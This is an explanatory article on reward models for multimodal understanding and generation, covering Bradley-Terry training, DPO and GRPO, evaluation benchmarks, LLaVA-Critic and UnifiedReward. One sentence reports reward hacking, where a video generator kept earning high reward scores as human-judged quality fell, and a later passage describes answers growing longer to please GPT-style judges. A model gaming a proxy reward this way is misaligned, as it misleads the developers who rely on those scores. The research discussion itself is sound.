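# Unified reward models for multimodal understanding and generation

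## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to be unified?

A reward model is trained to predict which of an AI system's outputs people prefer. It takes an instruction and one or two outputs, and returns a score or a choice. Developers use these predictions in place of human opinions, either to select outputs or to train other models. Most reward models judge a single kind of output, such as images generated from text prompts. A unified multimodal reward model uses one set of weights to judge both text answers about images, videos or sound and generated images, videos or sound. Developers of unified models hope that one such model will judge better than several specialized ones, and that using it to train other systems will improve their outputs.

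### Standing in for human judges

People are the authority on what people like, but their judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, hired professional annotators, who labelled 182,000 comparisons of videos from 12 generators. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that checking a single pair of text answers takes about 65 seconds. At that rate, checking a million pairs from a training run would take about 18,000 hours, and people would have to do the work during the run because the outputs do not exist beforehand. The usual compromise, described in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025), is to collect a limited number of human preferences, train a reward model on them, and use that model to label the rest.

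The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A system generates N outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the generating system, so it has to generate N outputs every time someone wants one.

Two further uses change the generating model's weights. Both pursue roughly the goal that Liu and colleagues write as

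$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where *r* is the reward for output *x* on prompt *y*, *p* is the model in training and *p*ref is the same model before training. The term *D*KL measures how far the trained model has drifted from the original, and β sets the price of drifting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues this goal without reinforcement learning. It needs only pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and it raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. People can supply the pairs, or the developer can use a reward model to create them before training. In that case, the developer generates a batch of outputs for each prompt, has the reward model judge them, and pairs a good one with a bad one.

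Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the reward model throughout training. For each prompt, the model being trained generates a group of outputs, the reward model scores each one, and training favours those that score above their group's average. If three images for one prompt score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so training makes images like the last more likely and images like the first less likely. If the reward model gives all three the same score, the group provides no training signal. GRPO can also train the reward model itself, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes from training a generator.

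Errors in the reward model's scores carry over into each of these uses. Liu and colleagues warn of reward hacking in their own system, where the reward model keeps giving high scores even as human assessors see video quality fall markedly.

### From comparisons to scores

Much preference data comes as pairs with a winner and a loser. The standard way to turn such pairs into a model that gives scores is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after the two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the winner, and penalises the reward model when that probability is low:

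$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log P(w \succ l)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred output 1.2 and the rejected output 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the other output, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. It widens the gap when the model already scores the preferred output higher, and adjusts the scores more strongly when the model scores the rejected output higher.

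The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score on its own does not indicate whether an output is good.

An alternative is regression, in which annotators give each output a mark and the model is trained to predict it, with squared error as the loss. Liu and colleagues could compare the two methods fairly because the same annotators had given both pairwise preferences and marks from 1 to 5. The Bradley-Terry models agreed with human preferences more often at every training set size. They suggest this is because marks lose information, since annotators who give two videos the same mark can often still say which is better. Their comparison covered only video and one small base model with two billion parameters.

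The plain loss cannot represent a tie. Liu and colleagues found that their model often gave quite different scores to two outputs that annotators had called tied, so they switched to a variant that assigns a probability to a tie as well as to each output winning. With their settings, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would make a tie the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 0.61.

### Forms of judging

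A model trained this way is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number from an added output layer. Developers usually add this layer to a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output and gives its judgment as text, often with reasons. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built one of each in *Omni-Reward*, and say they added the generative model because a single number doesn't explain the judgment behind it.

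Reward models also differ in how many outputs they evaluate at once. Pointwise scoring rates one output on its own, while pairwise ranking compares two and selects the better one. A generative model can do either, depending on the instruction. For example, it may write "4 out of 5" about one image, or that the first image is better than the second. Scalar models normally score pointwise even though they learn from pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two scores only during training.

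A pointwise model needs ten calls to rank ten outputs, whereas comparing every pair takes 45. GRPO requires a score for each output, which pointwise scoring gives directly. Pairwise judgments can also depend on which output comes first, so Li and colleagues have a judge compare each pair five times in shuffled order and take the majority vote.

A reward model's input depends on the task. In an understanding task, the output is text about an input image, video or sound. One example in the data of Jin and colleagues pairs a photograph of two cats resting by a pair of shoes with a request for a two-stanza poem that sets the scene. The reward model must check the poem against the photograph. In a generation task, the output is itself an image, video, sound or 3D object. If a system produces a short video from the prompt "a cute dog is playing a ball", the reward model must check that the video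 matches the prompt and that the ball moves realistically. Image editing, where a system alters a picture on instruction, counts as generation.

### The specialists

Until 2025, developers mostly built a separate reward model for each of these tasks. For images, they had earlier relied on general measures such as the CLIP score, a model's estimate of how well a caption fits a picture. Wang and colleagues consider such measures a poor guide to what people prefer. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, all from 2023, learned to score generated images from human preferences. The first two are versions of CLIP retrained on human choices between images. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) describes this early work as mostly fine-tuned CLIP encoders or regressors trained on preference data.

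Reward models for video came next. *VideoScore* (2024) aimed to approximate human feedback on generated clips. VideoReward, from Liu and colleagues, scores each video separately for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. VisionReward (2024) covers both images and video. According to the review *A Survey* (2025), it breaks human preference down into a series of judgement questions and takes a weighted sum of the answers. However, it trains separate models for images and video, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the two models share a method but not weights. For understanding tasks, LLaVA-Critic judged text answers about images.

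Specialist reward models can become less accurate as newer generators replace the ones whose outputs they were trained on. In tests by Liu and colleagues, who were introducing a competing model, VideoScore agreed with human annotators on 72% of untied pairs of short clips from older generators, but on only 50%, which is chance level, when most of the generators were newer. *RewardVerse* (2026), which trains a new video reward model, still includes VideoScore, VideoReward and VisionReward among its baselines.

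### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have already labelled and count how often it picks the output people preferred. The version without ties drops every pair that the annotators called equal, so random guessing scores 50%. The version with ties keeps those pairs, and the model must pick the first output, the second, or a tie.

This second version is a problem for scalar models because they almost never give two outputs exactly the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the problem in machine translation, where human raters tied on 42% to 53% of pairs, while two leading scalar metrics tied on at most 1.3%. The paper proposes counting a pair as a tie if its scores differ by less than a threshold. Our scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would tie with a threshold of 1 but not with a threshold of 0.5. The procedure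 tries the possible thresholds and keeps the one with the highest accuracy.

It makes that choice on the test data itself. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as the fairest way to compare metrics, but they also found that a threshold tuned on one year's Chinese–English translations did not suit the next year's, which contained many more ties. Jin and colleagues use the same method for scalar reward models, while generative models in their tests have to output "tie" themselves. Scalar models therefore have an advantage in the with-ties figures that they would not have on new data.

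When accuracy includes ties, the score a metric can get without judging quality also varies. In one of the translation tests of Deutsch and colleagues, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53%, against 61% for the best real metric. Liu and colleagues report a random baseline for motion quality of 59% with ties and 50% without. A score of 60% with ties may therefore mean very little, so readers need to see the random baseline too.

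Four benchmarks, or fixed test sets, account for most of the published comparisons of unified reward models:

- VL-RewardBench contains 1,250 pairs of text answers about images: 183 on general requests, 749 on hallucination (claims about things that the image does not show) and 318 on reasoning.
- GenAI-Bench contains 9,810 human-labelled examples of image generation, video generation and image editing, and its videos are two-second clips from older generators.
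- VideoGen-RewardBench contains about 26,500 pairs of generated videos, mostly longer and from newer systems, with human preferences overall and for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt.
- Omni-RewardBench contains 3,725 pairs across nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, and each pair comes with a written criterion that says what to judge.

For the general and hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues kept only pairs that four small vision-language models had all misjudged, then checked the labels by hand. One of the four, Qwen2-VL-7B, scores 28% on the finished benchmark, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This selection partly explains the low score. Any model built on a similar base also starts unusually low, so its improvement on the benchmark needs to be interpreted with caution.

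A reward model cannot agree perfectly with people, because people disagree with one another. VL-RewardBench's annotators reached an average kappa of 0.70 on a sample of 100 pairs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity. Still, a model's accuracy on pairs seems to predict its usefulness to some degree. Li and colleagues used vision-language models as judges for best-of-N selection on exam-style questions, and the gains had a correlation above 0.9 with the judges' accuracy on the benchmark.

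### Three meanings of "unified"

Developers use the word "unified" for at least three kinds of breadth, and a model can have one without the others.

A reward model may be unified across modalities, meaning that it uses the same weights to score images and video, and sometimes audio and 3D objects too. Jin and colleagues complain of "modality imbalance" because most reward models deal with text and images, with little support for other modalities.

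A reward model may be unified across understanding and generation. Wang and colleagues use "unified" this way in their paper's title, and their model, UnifiedReward, judges answers about images and videos as well as generated images and videos. A model that scored only generated images and videos would cover two modalities but not both tasks. Demand for reward models that cover both comes partly from generative models that also interpret images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists many of these and describes GRPO as a key method for aligning them. Such a model needs a reward for its text and a reward for its images, and according to *AlphaGRPO*, earlier attempts to train both together relied on rewards designed separately for each task.

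Finally, a reward model may be unified across criteria, so that it can apply whatever standard the user states. Ordinary preference pairs record which response won but not why, and a model trained on them learns one fixed, unstated idea of quality, which Jin and colleagues call "preference rigidity". In their cat example, the criterion is whether the first stanza vividly describes the animals' looks and positions, and the annotators chose the second poem. Someone who cared mainly about metre might have chosen the first poem, but a model with a single built-in standard would have to give both readers the same answer.

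## How does a model learn to judge answers about images?

General-purpose reward models for images started by judging text answers. In October 2024, researchers at ByteDance and the University of Maryland released LLaVA-Critic, two vision-language models with 7 and 72 billion parameters that judge what other models write about a picture. Developers often paid to use OpenAI's GPT-4V or GPT-4o as the judge. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) built LLaVA-Critic as a free, open alternative, both to score benchmarks and to create preference data for training. An earlier open judge, Prometheus-Vision, could score an answer against a user's criteria but could not follow an instruction to compare two answers.

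### The training examples

LLaVA-Critic learned from about 113,000 examples of judging, which cover 46,000 images. In most of them the model scores one answer, and in the rest it chooses between two.

| Type | Source of the answers | Examples | Who supplied the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Mostly VLFeedback, which holds answers from 12 models | 72,800 | GPT-4o |
| Pairwise | VLFeedback, clear preferences | 20,000 | GPT-4V |
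| Pairwise | VLFeedback, ties | 5,000 | GPT-4V |
| Pairwise | LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Human annotators |
| Pairwise | RLHF-V | 5,700 | People who corrected a model's answer |

For the pointwise examples, Xiong and colleagues took questions and images from eight public datasets, which range from everyday conversation to medical images. They took the judging instructions from seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as judge. GPT-4o then followed each instruction to score an answer and explain the score. Some instructions require comparing the answer with a reference, which GPT-4o often wrote as well.

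The pairwise examples started from existing preferences. GPT-4V had rated the VLFeedback answers on three dimensions, and the researchers kept pairs whose ratings differed by more than 0.6 on average, plus 5,000 pairs with identical ratings as ties. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for every preference. For the human-labelled pairs, this reason is a guess at why someone preferred that answer.

### From prompt to verdict

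One LLaVA-Critic training example pairs an image of a small red train in a park with a question about what is visible. The answer to be judged mentions four red cars and some potted plants. The target output contains praise for the description, a note that the train is stationary rather than travelling, and a final score of 85. A pairwise version adds a second answer that counts six cars, and the model is trained to state that the answer with four cars is better, then explain why. The researchers wrote 30 templates for the pairwise instruction. Some list criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, while others just ask for an expert opinion.

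Training uses the ordinary loss for language models, applied to both the verdict and the reason:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*x* is everything in the prompt (the image, question, answers and criteria), and *y*₁ to *y*T are the tokens, or pieces of text, of the target output. The loss is higher when the model gives a low probability to the next correct token. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it treats a score as text. If the target score is 9, the loss is the same for a model that favours 8 as for one that favours 2 equally strongly. Reasons are much longer than verdicts, so they supply most of the terms in the sum.

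Xiong and colleagues kept the reasons so that users could see what a judgment rests on. In one of their examples, the untrained 7B model mistakes a handwritten seven for a cross and prefers the answer that makes the same error. LLaVA-Critic picks the right answer and identifies the digit in its explanation. The researchers did not train a version without reasons, so their results cannot show whether reasons improve the verdicts. In the pairwise examples the preference comes first, so the model has already chosen before it starts to explain.

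### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

Xiong and colleagues ran three main tests of LLaVA-Critic. The first compared its scores with GPT-4o's on 14,174 answers from 13 models across seven benchmarks. The second used 2,000 human-labelled pairs sampled from WildVision Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Both tests used types of judging instruction that had appeared in training. The third test, MLLM-as-a-Judge, used unfamiliar instructions and human labels, with 7,756 examples for scoring and 5,719 for comparison, drawn from 14 datasets.

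| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | WildVision pairs, no ties | MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, no ties | Correlation with human scores, MLLM-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (base) | 0.364 | 64.0% | 55.0% | 0.151 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 72.2% | 68.9% | 0.314 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B (base) | 0.634 | 70.8% | 70.1% | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 0.393 |
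| GPT-4o | – | 73.4% | 73.6% | 0.439 |

Training raised the 7B model's score on the unfamiliar pairs by almost 14 points, but the 72B model's by only 1.4. The 72B base model could already compare answers better than the trained 7B model, so using a larger model seems to provide most of what training added at 7B. Training also improved the scoring of single answers at both sizes. LLaVA-Critic-72B leads GPT-4o on WildVision by at most four pairs out of 2,000, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

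Training on both pointwise and pairwise examples also worked better than training on either kind alone. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, the 7B model reached 66.4% with only pointwise examples, 65.9% with only pairwise examples, and 68.3% with both. Adding the ties brought it to 68.9%.

### Learning from another model's judgment

GPT-4o or GPT-4V supplied about 87% of the verdicts in LLaVA-Critic's training data, and GPT-4o wrote all the reasons. This is distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. LLaVA-Critic therefore learns mainly to predict how a GPT model would rate an answer. That is useful as long as the GPT models' verdicts match people's, but more data of the same kind would not correct the GPT models' mistakes.

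LLaVA-Critic may have learned GPT-4o's weakness on charts. Training lowered accuracy on chart pairs from 54% to 49% for the 7B model and from 57% to 53% for the 72B model, even though it raised the average over all datasets. GPT-4o scored 51% on the same pairs. The test could also be at fault, because Xiong and colleagues had to rebuild part of it. They measured about 50% for GPT-4V on charts, compared with the 85% originally reported.

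### Using the verdicts for training

Xiong and colleagues next used LLaVA-Critic to create preference pairs for DPO. LLaVA-OneVision wrote five answers to each question, and LLaVA-Critic compared every pair in both orders, since order can affect the verdict. That makes 20 comparisons. Each answer *i* then received a total:

$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

In this formula, *a*ki is the score of answer *i* relative to answer *k*. An answer gets a high total if it scores highly against the others and they score poorly against it. The researchers used the answers with the highest and lowest totals as the preferred and rejected outputs, and repeated the process for three rounds.

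The 7B model improved on all six open-ended benchmarks. For example, its score rose from 54.0 to 67.3 on WildVision-Bench and from 90.7 to 100.3 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, where scores are relative to a reference and can exceed 100. Using LLaVA-Critic again to choose the best of five answers from the improved model raised the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score to 102.0.

With the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B as judge instead of LLaVA-Critic, the scores still reached 66.6 and 98.6. On five of the six benchmarks, the untrained judge produced at least 80% of the improvement. Choosing the best and worst of five answers after 20 comparisons may be easier than choosing between two answers of similar quality. A reward model from LLaVA-RLHF, trained on human preferences, gave smaller gains than LLaVA-Critic on five benchmarks and a larger gain on hallucination.

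The benchmarks also favour this kind of training, because they mostly use GPT models as judges and several supplied instructions for LLaVA-Critic's training data. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, which need no judge, the 7B model's scores barely changed, going from 80.8 to 80.3 on MMBench and from 61.7 to 62.3 on MMStar. DPO made the model's answers more appealing to GPT judges, but there is little sign that it made the model better at understanding images.

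### Scalar models for the same job

Two models judge text answers about images without generating any text. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, built IXC-2.5-Reward, which also judges answers about videos. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, built a similar model for images that puts more emphasis on long chains of reasoning. Both start from a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters.

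Such a model turns each token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally, its last layer converts a hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward replace that layer with one that produces a single number, the score. IXC-2.5-Reward computes it from the average of all the tokens' hidden states, while Skywork-VL Reward uses only the final hidden state, after the end of the answer. Both train with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers and leave the image-processing part of the model unchanged.

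This design should make scoring faster. A generative model runs again for each token it writes, so a 100-token explanation takes about 100 extra steps, whereas a scalar model finishes after reading the answer. Zang and colleagues report no timings, so the actual speedup is unclear.

A drawback of IXC-2.5-Reward is that its scores don't show why an answer was rated badly. Zang and colleagues used the model to look for faulty examples in training datasets, and found that low-scoring examples had invented details, empty answers or questions paired with the wrong image. Human experts then had to work out what was wrong with each one. LLaVA-Critic would have given a reason, though that reason might have been wrong.

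GPT also influences scalar models. Both teams included LLaVA-Critic's data in their training sets. Skywork-VL Reward's developers also had GPT-4o rewrite some preferred answers that had scored poorly or only slightly higher than the rejected ones, which could teach the model to reward GPT-4o's style. But they also added about 50,000 comparisons of answers to maths and science problems, which human annotators had judged for correctness and reasoning.

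Zang and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that their reward model would not equate length with quality. When they skipped this step and used the resulting reward model for reinforcement learning, the trained chat model's answers grew from an average of 274 tokens to 361, and its scores rose on all four benchmarks with GPT-style judges, including WildVision-Bench. They kept the filter anyway because they thought the longer answers were worse for users. Some of LLaVA-Critic's gains on the same benchmarks could also come from length. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, an answer about a dog painted as the Mona Lisa grows from one paragraph to six.

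### Does learning to judge improve answering?

In August 2025, a team that included several of LLaVA-Critic's developers tried a different way of training on its pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, removed GPT-4o's reasons and the detailed criteria from the 40,000 pairwise examples, leaving only the image, question, answers and preference. They worried that a model trained on the reasons would merely repeat GPT's views. Instead, the model had to write its own reasoning before each verdict, and GRPO rewarded it according to

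$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

where *r*pref is 1 if the verdict matches the label and *r*format is 1 if the output has the required layout. A correct verdict in the right layout earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1. The reasoning is now the model's own, but GPT-4V still supplied more than 60% of the labels.

This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on two judging benchmarks from 61.3 to 68.1. Supervised training on LLaVA-Critic's full data, including GPT-4o's written reasons, raised the same model's average to only 62.5. The two runs differ in several ways, so the gap does not show that the written reasons were useless. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning did best on one of the two benchmarks.

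More surprisingly, the model also became better at answering questions, although it had practised only judging. Wang and colleagues report a relative gain of 5.7% in the overall average, from 54.28 to 57.38. That average includes the two judging benchmarks. Without them, the gain is about 2.8 points, from 53.6 to 56.4.

Part of the gain comes from reasoning before answering. To measure that part, the researchers trained another model with a reward only for the layout of its responses. Its score rose from 42.1 to 43.9 on image reasoning but fell from 58.6 to 57.4 on perception and general questions. The model trained with the full reward scored 45.8 and 60.7. Deciding which of two answers fits a picture therefore seems to teach a model to look more carefully.

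Training a model to judge helps it answer questions more than training it to answer questions helps it judge. Researchers had earlier trained four models from the same Qwen base to answer questions, and all four were worse judges than the base itself, with judging averages between 32.3 and 59.8. When Wang and colleagues trained one of these, ThinkLite-VL-7B, to judge, its judging average rose from 57.2 to 64.9 and its answering average from 56.7 to 57.5.

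Judging and answering scores both rose for roughly the first 200 training steps. After that, judging scores fluctuated, while answering scores peaked at around step 350 and then declined. Wang and colleagues call the overall pattern evidence of a direct link, but their layout experiment is stronger evidence, because two abilities can rise together early in training for many reasons.

LLaVA-Critic-R1 can also choose among its own answers. In one test, it wrote 128 answers per question and compared them in a knockout tournament. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, this raised its score from 55.2 to 66.4, while taking the most common answer gave 60.0. At least one of the 128 answers was correct for 95.9% of questions. Lucky guesses inflate that figure, but the model still often failed to select a correct answer it had written.

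### Text answers only

All these reward models judge text. Their training data contains no examples in which the image is the output, so they have not learned to judge whether a generated image follows its prompt or whether a hand has too many fingers. The underlying vision-language models already accept images as input, so they mainly lack preference data about generated images. UnifiedReward adds this data to examples reused from LLaVA-Critic.

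## How does UnifiedReward judge images, videos and text answers with one model?

Wang, Zang and colleagues released UnifiedReward in March 2025 and revised their paper on it in February 2026. Like LLaVA-Critic-7B, the model starts from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, takes an instruction and generates a written judgment. It differs mainly in its training data, which covers judging generated images, generated videos, answers about images and answers about videos. The developers phrased these four tasks as instructions with written answers and trained one set of weights on all of them. Judging generated videos needs no new component because LLaVA-OneVision can already process text, images and video frames as one sequence.

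### Assembling the training data

The developers combined about 236,000 examples from eight existing datasets and gathered no new preferences. About 69,000 of the examples are for image generation, 50,000 for image understanding, 67,000 for video generation and 51,000 for video understanding. Hugging Face's *UnifiedReward Training Data* (2025) lists the converted datasets, which anyone can download.

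| Judging task | Dataset | Comparisons | Single scores | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | EvalMuse | 3,000 | 33,000 | People |
| Image generation | HPD | 26,000 | – | People |
| Image generation | Open-Image-Preferences | 7,000 | – | People |
| Image understanding | LLaVA-Critic | 25,000 | 25,000 | Mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4V |
| Video generation | VideoDPO | 10,000 | – | An automatic scoring system |
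| Video generation | LiFT-HRA | – | 20,000 | People |
| Video generation | VideoFeedback | – | 37,000 | People |
| Video understanding | ShareGPTVideo | 17,000 | 34,000 | A language model |

These datasets record preferences in different ways, and the developers had to turn each into text. Each HPD example has two images for one prompt and the number of people who chose each image. If 18 people chose the first image and 8 chose the second, the model is trained on the statement that image 1 is better than image 2. A vote of 14 to 12 would produce the same statement, so the model does not learn how divided people were.

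In EvalMuse, at least three annotators rate each image from 1 to 5 and note which elements of the prompt appear in it. The developers average the ratings and count an element as present if at least two annotators found it. The training text includes both the average and the list of elements. To make comparisons from the same data, the developers pair the highest-rated image for a prompt with the lowest-rated one. These pairs are probably easier to judge than most pairs the model will judge in use, because the gap in ratings is as wide as possible.

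ShareGPTVideo contains pairs of answers to questions about videos, with a score for each answer. Each pair therefore yields three examples: a comparison and two single scores. All 51,000 examples for video understanding come from 17,000 pairs, 1,000 of which the developers kept for testing. Open-Image-Preferences and VideoDPO already pair winners with losers, so the developers only had to put them into the right wording.

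The developers describe all the data as human preference data, but models supplied at least 40% of the labels. People labelled all the image generation data and the generated videos that were scored individually. A language model supplied every label for answers about videos, including those on the 1,000 test pairs. High accuracy on these pairs shows that UnifiedReward's judgments match that language model's, which may differ from people's. The comparisons between generated videos come from VideoDPO's automatic scoring system, so the training data includes no human choices between two generated videos.

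### From example to verdict

For a generated image or video, the model receives the output and the caption it was generated from. For a text answer, it receives the image or video, the question and the answer. To compare two generated images, it therefore receives both images and their shared caption, and to compare two answers about an image, it receives the image, the question and both answers.

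The developers' Hugging Face model card for *Unified-Reward-7B* gives a sample prompt that reuses LLaVA-Critic's example of the handwritten seven. The prompt asks the model to decide which of two answers is better and explain why. To score a single answer, the user removes the other one and asks for a mark out of 100.

The developers gave the verdicts in every comparison dataset the same form, "image 1 is better than image 2", with "video" or "response" in place of "image" where needed. They kept any reasons a dataset included, such as GPT-4o's explanations in LLaVA-Critic and human annotators' reasons in LiFT-HRA. Many other examples have only a verdict. The model takes about one second to give a verdict alone and about three seconds to add a brief reason.

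Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as LLaVA-Critic, computed only on the target answer. The model reads the caption, question and images, but the loss doesn't penalize it for failing to predict them, so training focuses on the judgment.

A bare comparison has fixed wording, which the model soon learns, so only the first number remains hard to predict. The second number follows from the first and adds almost nothing to this loss.

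Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this penalises a low probability for the preferred output. But a scalar model computes that probability from two separate scores, whereas UnifiedReward takes both outputs as input before choosing one. It can use differences between them, such as an object that appears in only one image. The comparison doesn't produce a score for either image, so the developers trained pointwise scoring as a separate skill, which accounts for about 63% of the examples.

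The developers trained UnifiedReward on only eight H100 GPUs, which fit in a single server, with a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

### Scores on different scales

The developers standardised the comparisons but not the single scores. Each dataset keeps its own score range and layout, and the instruction specifies which to use. This let the developers keep the original scores without deciding how one group's 3 out of 5 converts to another group's scale. The model also learned to follow several scoring systems.

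The drawback is that scores from different tasks are not comparable. For example, UnifiedReward might give a text answer 85 on a scale of 0 to 100 and a generated image 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.85 for the text and 0.88 for the image. Measuring each score from the bottom of its scale gives 0.85 for both, because the image is 3.4 points above the minimum out of a possible 4.

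Choosing the right formula would not solve the problem, because human annotators set the standard for the images and GPT-4o set it for the text answers, and one standard may be more lenient than the other. No example in the training data compares an image with a text answer, so the data doesn't put the two standards on a common scale.

The problem does not arise when comparing outputs for one prompt with one instruction, as in best-of-N selection, but it matters when a developer uses UnifiedReward to train a single system on both text and images. If the training method uses raw scores, a task marked out of 100 will have far larger differences between outputs than a task marked out of 5 and could dominate training, so the developer would have to rescale the scores first. A fixed quality threshold, such as keeping everything above 80%, would also mean something different for each task.

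### Choosing one good output and one bad one

The developers use UnifiedReward's pairwise comparisons and individual scores together to create preference pairs for DPO. For each prompt, the system they want to improve generates ten outputs. UnifiedReward splits them into five pairs and compares the two outputs in each. The five winners go into a "chosen" list and the five losers into a "rejected" list. UnifiedReward then scores all ten outputs separately. The highest-scoring output on the chosen list becomes the preferred output, and the lowest-scoring output on the rejected list becomes the rejected one.

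Here is an invented example with ten images, A to J:

| Comparison | Winner and its score | Loser and its score |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, 4.2 | B, 3.1 |
| C against D | C, 3.6 | D, 2.4 |
| E against F | F, 4.0 | E, 4.5 |
| G against H | G, 3.8 | H, 1.9 |
| I against J | I, 3.3 | J, 2.8 |

The resulting pair is A and H, although the model never compared them directly. Image E has the highest score, but it lost to F, so it cannot be the preferred output. If the developers had used scores alone, they would have trained the generator to imitate E. The two-stage method guards against an occasional inflated score by requiring the preferred output to win a comparison and score well.

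If every comparison is correct, the best of the ten outputs always ends up on the chosen list and the worst on the rejected list, however the developers paired them. But comparisons can be wrong. F may have beaten E only because of the order in which the model saw them, and the method would then have discarded the best image. To reduce this risk with LLaVA-Critic, Xiong and colleagues compared every pair of answers in both orders. UnifiedReward makes only five comparisons for ten outputs, so it compares each pair in only one order.

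In general, the method needs *N*/2 comparisons and *N* scores:

$$\frac{N}{2} + N = 1.5N, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{N(N-1)}{2} \text{ to compare every pair}$$

Ten outputs need 15 judgements instead of 45. The developers built 14,000 preference pairs for most of their DPO experiments. At one pair per prompt and one second per judgement, one copy of the model would take about 58 hours to make 15 judgements per prompt, and about 175 hours to make 45.

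This saving doesn't require scores. Comparisons alone could find the best and worst of ten outputs in 13 steps. Five comparisons would split the outputs into winners and losers, four would find the best winner, and four would find the worst loser. This would take slightly less computation, but a single mistaken comparison at any step could remove the best output. The stronger reason to use scores is that they provide a second assessment of each output.

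### Do both stages help?

To test the method, the developers used UnifiedReward in four ways to build preference pairs for SDXL, a text-to-image model. They trained SDXL separately on each set of pairs with the same budget. Three specialist reward models then scored the images from each trained version.

| How the developers chose the pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 57.82 | 32.61 | 0.84 |
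| At random | 58.32 | 31.49 | 0.75 |
| Scores only | 60.89 | 32.56 | 0.94 |
| Comparisons only | 62.94 | 33.14 | 1.01 |
| Both stages | 68.28 | 34.46 | 1.09 |

Random pairs raised PickScore by only 0.5 and lowered the other two measures, so DPO helped little unless the pairs reflected some judgment of quality. The gains from the other methods therefore did not come simply from training SDXL on more of its own images.

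Comparisons worked better than scores on all three measures, possibly because scores often fail to separate similar outputs. If the model gives only whole marks from 1 to 5, at least two of any ten outputs must get the same mark, and several may share the top one, whereas in a comparison the model has to choose between them.

Using both stages worked best. It raised PickScore by 10.5 points, about twice the 5.1 points from comparisons alone. The advantage was smaller on ImageReward, where both stages added 0.25 and comparisons alone added 0.17. The last three methods rank in the same order on all three measures, which makes the result more credible than a lead on one measure would. But the developers report one figure for each setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The measures are also reward models, and the experiment does not show whether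 people would notice the difference.

### How much does the base model contribute?

The developers also trained UnifiedReward on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a newer family of vision-language models. The GenAI-Bench figures in the table below leave out ties. For VL-RewardBench, the overall figure is the accuracy across all pairs, and the category average gives equal weight to general requests, hallucination and reasoning.

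| Base model | GenAI-Bench images | GenAI-Bench videos | VL-RewardBench overall | VL-RewardBench category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before training | 53.2 | 51.4 | 29.6 | 36.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.9 | 77.2 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 68.9 | 78.5 | 72.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.0 | 82.5 | 77.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.0 | 85.9 | 81.5 | 79.3 |

Replacing the LLaVA base model with a Qwen model of the same size raised accuracy by about five points on both generated images and generated videos, and raised the overall VL-RewardBench score by 11.6 points. Even the 3B Qwen model, with less than half as many parameters, beat the LLaVA-based model on everything except generated images.

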